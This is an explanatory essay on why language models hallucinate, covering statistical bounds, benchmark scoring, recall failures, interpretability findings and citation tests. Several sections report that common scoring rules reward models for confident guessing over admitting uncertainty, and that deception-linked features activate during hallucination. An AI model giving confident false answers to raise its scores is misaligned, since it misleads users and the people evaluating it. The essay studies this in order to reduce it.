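The bound can be close to the actual error rate, as with a birthday that never appeared in the training text. One date is valid and 364 are errors. A model with no information about the birthday gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, which makes up half the test, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is 0.5. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. A model that guesses at random is wrong 364 times in 365, also 99.7%.

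The remaining term, $\delta$, compares the total probability that the model gives to statements above the threshold with their share of the text. Pretraining should keep $\delta$ small, because if the model gave those statements too much probability overall, scaling those probabilities down by the same factor would improve its predictions, and training would not normally stop there. A model that always declines to answer makes no errors, but its $\delta$ is large because ordinary text contains many facts. Post-training can also move a model away from calibration, as it did with GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. Kalai and colleagues therefore describe hallucinations as inevitable only for base models.

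### Facts that appear once

A model can learn spelling patterns from enough examples and apply them to new cases, so Kalai and colleagues expect spelling errors to disappear with scale. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn one only if the training text includes it, and the number of birthday errors depends on how many birthdays the text left out.

Nobody can count missing facts directly, but researchers can estimate them with a method that I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 birds, 20 of which belong to species that appear only once in the notebook. The chance that the next bird is from a new species is then about 20%. This is because, if you took out each record in turn and compared it with the other 99, the species would be new for exactly the 20 birds whose species appears once.

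The same reasoning applies to birthdays. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthdays are stated only once, then about 20% of the birthday statements in similar text will be about people whose birthdays aren't in the training text. A calibrated base model states birthdays as often as they appear in ordinary text, so it should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

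The full theorem covers facts with no pattern behind them, and holds with a probability of at least 99%:

$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta.$$

$\text{sr}$ is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, $N$ is the number of examples, and $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$. For birthdays, the second term is about half a percentage point. The third is 12 points if $N$ is a million and half a point if $N$ is a billion, so the theorem guarantees an error rate close to 20% only when $N$ is very large.

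The 20% is a share of statements, not of people. If 20 people's birthdays appear once each and 80 people's appear ten times each, the share that appears only once is 20 of 820 statements, or 2.4%. The theorem also assumes that users ask about people in the same proportions as the training text mentions them, so a test that concentrates on obscure people would produce more errors.

The theorem uses the share of birthdays seen once to estimate how many others are missing from the training data, so it can hold even if a model gets every once-seen birthday right. To show that the bound can hardly be raised, Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated model that memorises every fact it has seen, even once, and guesses the rest. Its error share is almost equal to the once-seen share. Hron and colleagues found that real models also fail to retain many facts they have seen once, so real models will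 probably make more errors than the theorem's minimum.

Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved the first version of this result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, for a model that generates text without a prompt and cannot decline. Their example is a post about Alexa Wilkins having a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. Predicting "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful in a phone keyboard, but the same skill lets a model generate lunches that never happened. If half of all such statements appear only once in the training text, a calibrated model should invent about half of those it generates. Kalai and Vempala caution that their theorem does not prove hallucination is inevitable, because post-training can reduce it, though it also makes the model less calibrated.

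These theorems describe idealised text, so experiments matter too. Kalai and colleagues say that a study by Miao and Kearns largely supports the predicted relationship between hallucination, calibration and facts that appear only once in the training data.

### Would more parameters or more text help?

The number of parameters appears nowhere in the formula, because it doesn't affect how many facts the training text left out.

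More text can lower the bound, though perhaps slowly. Kalai and Vempala point out that when a few items are very common and most are rare, the share of distinct items that appear exactly once often stays constant as the collection grows. The bound depends instead on once-seen items as a share of all statements, which does fall. If birthdays followed the distribution that Smith, Shock and colleagues estimated for scholarly concepts, with the $k$th most common item's frequency proportional to $k^{-1.23}$, that share would shrink in proportion to $N^{-0.19}$, where $N$ is the number of statements. Ten times as much text would then reduce it by about a third. The model would also need room for many more facts.

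A larger model isn't necessarily better at declining to answer, either. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a question in Māori. A small model with no ability in Māori can answer "I don't know", whereas a model with some ability has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. This is a thought experiment, but it fits the weak relationship between model size and guessing on Artificial Analysis' test.

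### Why a guess never loses

Post-training can teach a chatbot to decline questions that its base model would get wrong, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common scoring methods discourage this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. A model with a probability $p$ of being right gains $p$ points on average by answering and none by declining, so it does better by answering, however small $p$ is. A model that guessed the birthdays of 10,000 strangers would gain about 27 points and give more than 9,900 false answers.

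Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential tests, including GPQA (difficult science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, scores replies to real users out of 10. An unhelpful reply gets 3 or 4 and a fair one with factual errors gets 5 or 6, so a model may still score higher by making something up than by admitting it doesn't know. The researchers looked at the leaderboards in June 2025, and Artificial Analysis has since given some weight to avoiding hallucination in its headline ranking.

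A penalty for wrong answers removes the advantage of guessing. If a wrong answer costs $L$ points and declining scores zero, the average score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)L, \qquad \text{which is positive only if} \qquad p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of $t$, set $t = L/(1+L)$ and solve for the penalty:

$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}.$$

For $t = 0.75$, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The preprint mistakenly gives it as 2.) A model that is 80% sure then gains 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points on average by answering, while one that is 70% sure loses 0.2. The AA-Omniscience index uses a penalty of 1, which makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence. Teachers have long used such penalties. One reader of Astral Codex Ten sets zoology exams that deduct 0.3 points for a wrong answer, so a student should answer when at least 23% sure.

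The scoring rule can change which of two OpenAI models ranks higher. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and only 20.8% wrong, because it declined to answer the other 63.2%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but with a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, it would score −56 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini would score −5. Any penalty above about 0.08 points puts GPT-5-mini ahead.

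None of this proves that test scores cause chatbots to guess. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, a model's inability to retrieve a fact and its incentive to answer anyway, but don't separate them by experiment. It proposes doing so by comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer.

The incentive to guess could also be weaker than the argument implies. Guesses on hard questions are mostly wrong, so a developer loses little accuracy by preventing them, as the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro suggest. But companies compete for small leads on leaderboards, so losing even a few points might be enough to discourage them from preventing guesses.

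### Telling the model what an error costs

Kalai and colleagues don't think more hallucination tests will help much if the best-known tests still reward guessing. They propose "open-rubric" versions of existing tests, which state the scoring rule in each question. A model can then guess when there is no penalty for a wrong answer and decline to answer when the penalty is high.

To test this, they added a simple check against hallucination to four leading models from 2025. The model answers each SimpleQA question twice and declines if it judges that its two answers disagree. These are the results when the prompt didn't mention scoring, as percentages of 4,326 questions. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores.

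| | Right, no check | Wrong, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed a third of Claude's wrong answers and about two-thirds of those from the other models. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

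When the prompt included the scoring rule, the check improved every model's score at every penalty. This is partly by design, because at zero penalty the model picked the better of its two answers instead of declining, which raised accuracy by a point or two. The test therefore shows that open rubrics would favour this method, but not that developers would adopt it.

Stating the penalty also helped without the check, though the gains varied widely. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5's score rose from 5 to 18 points per hundred questions and Grok 4's from 2 to 22, but Gemini 3 Pro's only from 43 to 46. A clear instruction evidently can't replace training, since the models still answered far too often. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question.

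### Are hallucinations just guesses?

Scott Alexander takes the exam comparison further in the Astral Codex Ten post *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*. He dislikes the word "hallucination" because it suggests that a model has lost touch with reality or never had any contact with it. He thinks models guess as students do in exams, but without the embarrassment that stops most students from inventing a whole essay. His example is an essay that credits Thomas Edison with inventing the cotton gin in 1910, then explains how the cheap cotton-flavoured gin led to Prohibition. Alexander argues that models start out guessing all the time and that post-training is why they ever stop.

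Alexander originally called these outputs lies in the post's title, because researchers have found that features linked to deception activate when a model hallucinates. Friends talked him out of that title, since a model with no better answer than "John Smith" is giving its real best guess. The evidence from inside models is also ambiguous, because people's brain activity can differ between true and false memories even when they are equally convinced of both, as one of the blog's readers notes.

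Pretraining does penalize wrong predictions, although Alexander writes that training doesn't punish a wrong guess. As another reader points out, a model's loss is higher the less probability it gave to the token that really followed. But where the text states a fact, pretraining penalizes "I don't know" more than a well-spread guess. Suppose the text states a birthday the model doesn't know. If the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, its loss is $\log_2 365$, or 8.5 bits. If it gives half its probability to "unknown" and spreads the rest evenly over the dates, its loss is 9.5 bits.

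"Guess" describes an invented birthday or citation well, and it usefully suggests a remedy. It fits less well when a model repeats a common misconception, such as one of those in TruthfulQA, because the model may give that answer a high probability.

### Errors on facts the model has seen

The once-seen bound does not predict errors on facts that the training text repeats. Yet invented references were among the most notorious hallucinations, and even obscure papers tend to appear in several places, such as an author's CV and publication indexes. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may lack the capacity to store so many references. The *Nature* version suggests that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

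Other evidence supports this. Hron and colleagues' models got some facts wrong even after training on them repeatedly, and Guo and Li proved that a small memory can classify false claims as true even if it has been given every true one. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) reports that in 16% to 47% of the hallucinations it examined, the model had assigned a substantial probability to the right answer.

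Kalai and colleagues can reply that their general inequality covers these cases, because it holds whatever makes the classifier fail. For example, a model that predicts each word from only the two before it has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind" after "completely out of", since the "she" or "he" comes earlier in the sentence. If both are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, and more training text won't help. A model that uses more of the preceding words solves the problem easily. More computation at answer time can also help. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly found one.

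This reply keeps the theorem valid but makes it less useful as an explanation. If the inequality covers missing facts, limited space and poor design alike, a developer can't use it to identify which of them caused an error. The once-seen bound is much more specific, and it covers only facts that the model never saw.

### Can a model tell when it is unsure?

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, argue that transformers, the network design behind nearly all large language models, have no usable sign of their own uncertainty. If so, better scoring couldn't teach them which questions to decline. A transformer has to generate some continuation, so in their view it never chooses between answering and withholding an answer. Its probabilities reflect how common a wording is in similar text, not whether the statement is true. They conclude that incentives can change the style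 of the output but not the underlying cause of hallucination.

They are right that a probable statement can be false, especially when the falsehood is popular. But a model can generate "I don't know" like any other text, and Kalai and colleagues' SimpleQA results suggest that it can do so on the right questions. When the prompt told GPT-5-mini to make its best guess, the share of questions it declined fell from 63.2% to 1.5%. Right answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and wrong answers by 55.9, so only about 9% of the extra answers were right. Without that instruction, 43% of its answers were right. The model's choice of which questions to decline therefore separated likely errors from likely successes fairly well, whatever signal it relied on.

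Ackermann and Emanuilov's own evidence comes from a "Licensing Oracle", a separate program that checks claims against a structured database and makes the system decline to answer if they fail. They report that it prevented all false answers in their tests. That is a good argument for outside checks where a suitable database exists, but it doesn't show that a model has no internal signal. They also set a higher standard than Kalai and colleagues by asking what would eliminate hallucination. An imperfect signal can still reduce it a great deal.

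### Would people accept more refusals?

A developer might train a model to guess because customers prefer answers. One Astral Codex Ten reader writes that an AI that always said it didn't know wouldn't be worth the electricity. Another replies that people soon stop asking someone who makes up an answer to every question. Both readers are probably right about the extremes, but neither settles how often a useful model should decline to answer.

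GPT-5-mini's 63% would be intolerable in everyday use, although most everyday questions are much easier than SimpleQA's. The right amount of caution also depends on the question. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. Open rubrics address this by stating the penalty for an error, but users, as Kalai and colleagues admit, rarely put a confidence threshold in their questions, so the model would have to estimate the stakes itself.

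If users reward confident answers, developers will have a reason to build models that give them, even after the scoring changes on every leaderboard. This is a serious difficulty for the claim that better scoring would fix hallucination. A refusal disappoints users immediately, whereas they may notice the harm from a false answer only much later, or never.

### Proofs that hallucination is inevitable

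A different kind of theorem seems to make all of this pointless. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, proved that no language model can be right about everything, whatever its size, design or training data. (This is a different Xu from the co-author of *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*.) They define a hallucination as any output that differs from the correct one, and use a technique called diagonalisation. List all possible models and all possible questions, then define the correct answers so that each model gets at least one question wrong:

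| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Correct answer | no | yes | no |

The correct answer to question 1 is the opposite of model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 is the opposite of model 2's, and so on. If the questions allow more than two answers, the correct answer to each question can differ from the answers of all the models up to that point in the list. Model 3, for example, is then wrong on question 3 and every later question, so every model is wrong on infinitely many questions.

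The proof is valid, but it relies on a ground truth constructed to make the models fail, and real facts such as people's birthdays aren't constructed that way. Xu and colleagues also identify real tasks that are too hard for models, such as listing every string of $n$ letters from a two-letter alphabet. There are 1,024 such strings of length 10 and more than a million of length 20, so the work soon exceeds what any current model can do. Adding layers only raises the length at which models fail. This is a limit on scaling, but it has little to do with why models invent citations.

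Being wrong infinitely often also does not imply a high error rate. Suppose a model fails on every question longer than 10,000 words. There are infinitely many such questions, but if only one in a billion questions people ask is that long, these failures add only one error per billion questions. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that enough good training data and a suitable algorithm can make the probability of hallucination as small as one likes, even where Xu and colleagues' theorem holds.

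That result is less encouraging than it sounds, because the data must in effect cover nearly every question that people are likely to ask. Suzuki and colleagues assume nothing about how questions relate to answers, so a model has no pattern from which to work out an answer it hasn't seen. For birthdays, this brings back the problem of facts missing from the training text.

Xu and colleagues accept that their theorem offers little insight into probabilities, and that a model that never answers will never hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues describe a slightly more useful system that has a fixed list of questions and answers and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" to everything else. Under Xu and colleagues' theorem, if this system answers a sum that isn't on its list, such as 3 + 8, it must hallucinate in some possible world, but arithmetic in that world would have to be different, so that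 3 + 8 did not equal 11.

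## Can a model hold the right fact and still state a wrong one?

A model can hold the right fact and still state a wrong one. In one test, the leading models of late 2025 could supply nearly every fact when they were given the Wikipedia passage that came before it. Without the passage, they couldn't reliably answer questions on roughly a quarter to a third of the facts. Researchers have also found internal signals that respond to familiar names and can trigger an answer even when the model lacks the fact. Missing facts and incentives to guess therefore can't explain every hallucination.

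### Three failures behind one wrong answer

Suppose someone asks a model which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and it doesn't answer "Oasis". The model may never have stored the fact, or it may have stored it but failed to recall it from this question. It may also have recalled the fact, but something in the prompt or its memory made another answer more likely. More parameters might help the model store a missing fact, but wouldn't necessarily help it state one it has already stored.

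A wrong answer looks the same whether the model never stored the fact, failed to recall it, or had it overridden by something else, so researchers have to vary the conditions to tell these cases apart. To test storage, they give the model as many cues as they can without revealing the answer. To test recall, they remove those cues and see whether reasoning brings the fact back. To test for overriding, they start with a question the model reliably gets right, then add distracting text or alter the model's internal activity.

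### Stored but out of reach

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested how well 13 models store and recall 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave each model the page's text up to the point where the answer appears. The model then either completed the sentence or answered a question about it, without reasoning first. A fact counted as stored if, in eight attempts, more than half of the gradable replies to either task were right.

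To test recall, the researchers removed the passage and asked four questions, two direct ("Where did Oasis play their first gig?") and two reversed ("Who played their first gig at the Boardwalk?"). A model had to pass all four, by the same majority rule, to count as knowing the fact.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Without reasoning, these leading models failed the recall test on 26% to 34% of them, and with reasoning on 11% to 12%. Most of these failures were false answers, because the grading ignored refusals, which were rare. The difference between common and rare facts was mainly in recall, as these results for Gemini 3 Pro show:

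| | Most-viewed fifth of pages | Least-viewed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts recalled without reasoning | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Stored facts recalled with reasoning | 95.9% | 83.4% |

Increasing model size mainly improved how many facts models stored. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. Recall failures became more common, affecting up to 40% of facts when models answered without reasoning. Some of that rise is automatic, because only facts a model has stored can count as recall failures.

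The scoring explains part of the gap between storage and recall. A model had to succeed on only one of two tasks to pass the storage test, but had to answer all four questions correctly to pass the recall test. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse, so someone who asked only direct questions would see fewer failures than the headline figure. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that facts on Wikipedia are relatively prominent. A birthday that appeared once in the training text may well be missing from the model altogether.

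A model can also store a fact only partly. Suppose it has kept one bit of information about a fact with ten possible answers. If the passage rules out eight of them, that bit may be enough to choose between the other two, but without the passage, all ten remain possible. Some of the "lost keys" could therefore be facts that the model stored only partly, as would happen if its memory were overfull. The researchers tried to exclude answers that a reader could guess from the passage, but that doesn't rule out partial memories.

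The reverse questions are better evidence of a recall problem. Earlier work had found that a model trained on "A is B" often can't answer "What is B?", a weakness called the reversal curse. Calderon and colleagues found that models were worse at producing answers to reverse questions than to direct ones. When given four possible answers, the models could recognise the right one in both directions, and reverse questions were no harder than direct ones.

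### How reasoning brings facts back

In the models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, and at most about 20% of the facts they hadn't stored. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause by replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length.

This filler raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on a checked version of SimpleQA, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another set of factual questions. Ordinary reasoning reached about 28% and 57%, so for a single answer, most of the gain from reasoning came from extra computation alone. On SimpleQA, adding more filler helped only up to about 2,000 tokens, after which results got worse.

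The content of the reasoning mattered more when the researchers allowed up to 100 attempts per question. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model at first gave a wrong name. With reasoning on, it listed the earlier kings and correctly answered Birendra. The researchers then turned reasoning off and supplied the related facts from that list, leaving out any that gave away the answer. The model again answered correctly. Given filler of the same length, it named the seventh king.

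The facts a model generates as cues while reasoning toward an answer can be false. On SimpleQA, 41.4% of answers were right when every fact in the reasoning was correct, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Part of this gap arises because harder questions lead to more errors in both the reasoning and the answer, but some of it remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared attempts at the same question.

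Recall can probably improve without a larger model. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that reasoning models don't use their best reasoning for recall by default, and that further training can teach them to do better.

### Familiar names and invented papers

Failed recall doesn't explain why a model answers instead of declining. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a mechanism that may be part of the reason. The full study, on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, examines Claude 3.5 Haiku's features, which are patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to concepts. Researchers traced how features affect one another, then strengthened or weakened some to see how the output changed.

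Without the chat format, Claude completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", though Batkin is not a known athlete. In a chat, it declined to name a sport. The researchers found a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default in any chat. A familiar subject, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known answer" features that suppress the "can't answer" features, and Claude then answers.

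Claude also declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. But for Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. Some "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar. Changing them had these effects:

| Question | Usual response | Change to "known answer" features | New response |
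|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Declines | Strengthened | A seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Basketball | Weakened | Sometimes an uncertain word, such as "Underspecified" |
| A paper by Josh Batson | Declines | Strengthened | An invented answer |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | The wrong paper | Weakened | Declines |

These experiments are good evidence that the features affect whether Claude answers. But the changes had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, and strengthening the "unknown name" features didn't make Claude decline the question about Jordan. The researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. They also studied only a few prompts in one model.

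In its summary, Anthropic says such errors occur when Claude recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. That doesn't quite fit the Karpathy example, because Claude chose a well-known paper from the right field. The experiment also doesn't show whether Claude had stored the title of a paper Karpathy did write. Weakening the features made Claude refuse to answer rather than give the right title, so the mechanism explains why Claude answered but not why the answer was wrong.

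### The signal exists before post-training

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) had already reported similar signals in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A subject counted as known if the model got at least two details right, and as unknown if it got every detail wrong. One feature responded to known names, such as LeBron James and "Yellow Submarine", and another to unknown ones, such as Wilson Brown and "Turquoise Submarine".

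Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown subjects, and even a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals slightly and led the model to invent details about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in the two larger models.

The researchers found these features in the base model, before post-training had trained it to decline to answer. Pretraining had apparently produced a signal of familiarity, which post-training then connected to refusals. The signal also affects recall. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made later parts of the network, which normally retrieve details about the subject, attend less to the name.

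A separate feature partly predicted errors on questions that the model did answer. In a random pair of one wrong and one right answer, the feature was stronger for the wrong one about 73% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The feature could help a developer train a model to decline to answer, but it would miss many errors.

The fact that a model recognizes a name also doesn't reliably show that it knows a particular detail. This could be why the better models in Robertson and colleagues' test usually described the right subject but often got one detail wrong. It would fit the finding from HalluHard, the test of long conversations, that models guess more about obscure real things than about invented ones.

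### Confident errors about known facts

The wording of a prompt can make a model get a fact wrong that it normally gets right. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected trivia questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six. They then put each question after a short, unrelated text, such as a child's request for help with a school project, and kept the cases where the answer became wrong.

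They measured confidence in several ways, including the probability of the answer's first token, and set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors on known facts were above that threshold. Most of the models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, but Gemma 2 27B was about as confident in its errors as the 9-billion-parameter version, or slightly more so.

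One of the two prompts is a questionable test because a wrong answer might be a reasonable continuation of it. It describes a student called Bob who is less clever than his friend, needs only half marks and should guess if unsure. The other prompt, a child's request, doesn't have this problem, and about 20% of the errors it caused in Mistral 7B were still confident. About 20% of the model's errors had a probability of at least 0.5 before instruction training, and about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9 after it.

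Confident errors also tended to recur on the same questions when the prompt changed. Of the trivia questions that Llama 3.1 8B got confidently wrong with at least one of the two prompts, it got 27% confidently wrong with both, compared with under 4% expected by chance. A developer who relies on low confidence to catch hallucinations would therefore miss some of the same ones with both prompts.

Simhi and colleagues show that a model can give a wrong answer to a question it can normally answer. They don't show whether, after the added text, the model recalled the right answer and overrode it or failed to recall it. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* provides more direct evidence of overriding, reporting that models often give the right answer a substantial probability before stating a wrong one. The error Simhi and colleagues describe also differs from a confident mistake about something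 the model never knew. *HACK* (2025) includes this distinction in its classification by knowledge and certainty.

### When common facts displace rare ones

Some wrong answers would be right for a more common question. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) call this "knowledge overshadowing" in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*. A follow-up, *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025), gives the example of a model that names Kim Jong Un as a famous singer in North Korea because "North Korea" has overshadowed "singer". Similarly, a Qwen model named Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian, as a famous African researcher in machine learning.

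To measure the effect, the researchers trained models on pairs of related statements, one common and one rare. They then calculated

$$R = \frac{\text{share of rare prompts that get the common answer}}{\text{share of common prompts that get the common answer}}.$$

If a model gives the common answer to 90% of common prompts and, wrongly, to 45% of rare ones, $R$ is 0.5. In their experiments, $R$ rose in a straight line with the logarithm of each of three quantities:

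$$R(P)=\alpha\log\frac{P}{P_c}, \qquad R(L)=\beta\log\frac{L}{L_c}, \qquad R(S)=\gamma\log\frac{S}{S_c}.$$

$P$ is the number of common statements for each rare one. $L$ is the length of the prompt divided by the length of the part that makes it different, so $L$ is 7 if "singer" is one token in a seven-token prompt. $S$ is the number of parameters, and the other symbols are constants fitted to the data. Raising $P$ from 10 to 100 increases $R$ as much as raising it from 1 to 10 would, if the formula held that far. The lines can't continue forever, because the share of prompts that get the common answer can't exceed 100%.

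The third formula seems to imply that larger models hallucinate more, but the evidence for that is narrow. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, and the models came from several families, so size wasn't the only difference between them. The researchers trained them on at most about 20 million tokens. They drew these tokens at random from a vocabulary, so the training data had none of the many clues that real text gives to the meaning of a word like "singer".

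The formulas predicted error rates well, with an average error of 8%, when the team fine-tuned existing models on invented facts written in ordinary language. But those models were no larger. The paper has only a few examples from leading models, and none compares models of different sizes. In one, GPT-4o gave a dead cat in Schrödinger's box a 50% chance of being alive when the question was longer.

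Larger models mostly do better, not worse, on tests of real facts. Larger Llama models described the wrong subject less often, and Smith, Shock and colleagues found that larger models recall papers that are less famous. Overshadowing may cause a larger share of a big model's remaining errors, but the evidence doesn't show that it causes more errors overall.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to reverse the effect without retraining the model. Their software hides a word such as "African", compares the model's probabilities with and without it, and favours answers that depend on the word. On one of their own overshadowing tests, Mistral 7B's accuracy rose from 21.6% to 49.5%. The model could therefore produce many of the right answers once the common pattern had less influence.

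These experiments support blending better than the story of Henrietta the chicken does. They vary how common a related statement is, and the model substitutes that statement's answer more often as the statement becomes more common. Guesses that didn't depend on the particular associations in the training text wouldn't follow that pattern.

### New facts can damage old ones

Fine-tuning, which trains a model further on a smaller set of examples, can make it lose facts it once recalled. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), a study led by Zorik Gekhman, found that models learn new facts slowly through fine-tuning, and that hallucinations increase in proportion to the number of new facts they eventually learn. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) reproduced the effect.

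In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) investigated the cause using models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. As the smallest model learned 8,000 new facts, its accuracy on facts it already knew, but that were left out of the fine-tuning, fell from a peak of 93% to 78%. There was no such fall when they fine-tuned it only on facts it already knew.

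Next, the researchers taught the model that invented places were in real countries. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes for names. Training on a million facts about the realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 percentage points. Training on a million facts about the random codes lowered it by at most 4 points, although the model learned all of them. If the model had been running out of space to store facts, accuracy should have fallen by a similar amount in both cases.

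Kaplan and colleagues attribute the damage to interference. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes the model's answer for Milan towards Greece, because the two names have similar internal representations. When the researchers kept the model's output probabilities close to those of an earlier copy during fine-tuning, the drop in the first experiment shrank from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts.

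They count only errors on questions that the model could answer before, so their result doesn't rule out that fine-tuning also teaches models to guess. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier evidence that it does. When fine-tuned models were asked unfamiliar questions, they imitated the answers given for unfamiliar examples in the fine-tuning data. Both effects could occur in the same model.

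### What is left of the summary argument?

Marcus argues that language models essentially only mimic what people say in various contexts and never check facts. That describes Claude 3.5 Haiku fairly well when it ran without the chat format and named a sport for Batkin, but not the chat version, in which a signal of unfamiliarity can stop the same template from producing an answer. The summary argument is therefore wrong if its last step means that models have no internal sign of what they know.

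However, the model learns this signal from text, like everything else in its parameters, and the signal responds to how familiar a subject is, not to whether a particular statement about it is true. Karpathy's name was familiar, and that seems to have been enough to let the model give a false answer. Marcus is right that nothing in this process consults a source.

The argument's claim about storage is also too broad. Leading models often store prominent facts but fail to produce them, so Chiang's explanation, that details are lost in compression, accounts for fewer of their errors than it did for small models. It remains a good explanation for errors about facts that a model saw only once or twice in training. The experiments on overshadowing and fine-tuning support a related part of the argument, that similar facts in the parameters can interfere with one another.

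A larger model recognises more names. If its signal for particular details doesn't improve as much as its signal for names, it will also recognise more subjects well enough to answer questions about them but not well enough to answer correctly. No study here tests this directly, but it could help explain why larger models recall more facts without reliably guessing less.

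## Do errors disappear when the model is given its sources?

Giving a model its sources removes many errors but not all. On short factual questions, a strong model with web search gets about 95% right. In a February 2026 test of longer answers that had to cite sources, about 30% of even the best system's claims failed a check, mostly because the source was real but didn't support the claim. Blurred memory therefore can't be the only cause of hallucination.

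If a model gets a fact wrong because it never stored it, stored only part of it or can't recall it, a document that states the fact should correct the error. The document should also give the model less reason to guess. Errors that remain when the right text is in the prompt need another explanation. Web search is a less precise test than pasting in the text, because the system also has to find the right page and read enough of it.

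Results on short questions largely match what the memory explanations predict. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) report in *HalluHard* that the thinking version of GPT-5 gets 95.1% right on SimpleQA with search. That is close to the maximum, because an estimated 3% of the test's questions are faulty. Without search, GPT-5 got 41% right in Zhao and colleagues' test and 49% in Kalai and colleagues'.

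### A test that demands citations

Fan and colleagues designed HalluHard to stay difficult when models can search. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. One legal question asks whether a court may hear that a mechanic on trial for assaulting a nurse had talked the night before of visiting his mother in a distant city. Another model writes follow-up questions until the model being tested has replied three times. The model being tested is instructed to cite a source for each factual claim.

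A judging system then checks up to five claims from each reply. A claim fails if its source doesn't exist, doesn't match the citation or doesn't support what the model wrote. In one example, a model cites the SimpleQA paper to support the claim that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper is real, but the test's designers required answers that don't change over time.

Programming replies rarely cite sources, so the judge checks them for invented packages, functions and installation commands, and a single invention fails the whole reply. HalluHard's average "hallucination rate" therefore combines the percentage of claims that fail in three fields with the percentage of replies that fail in programming. It is measured only over what the model wrote, so it differs from the hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience.

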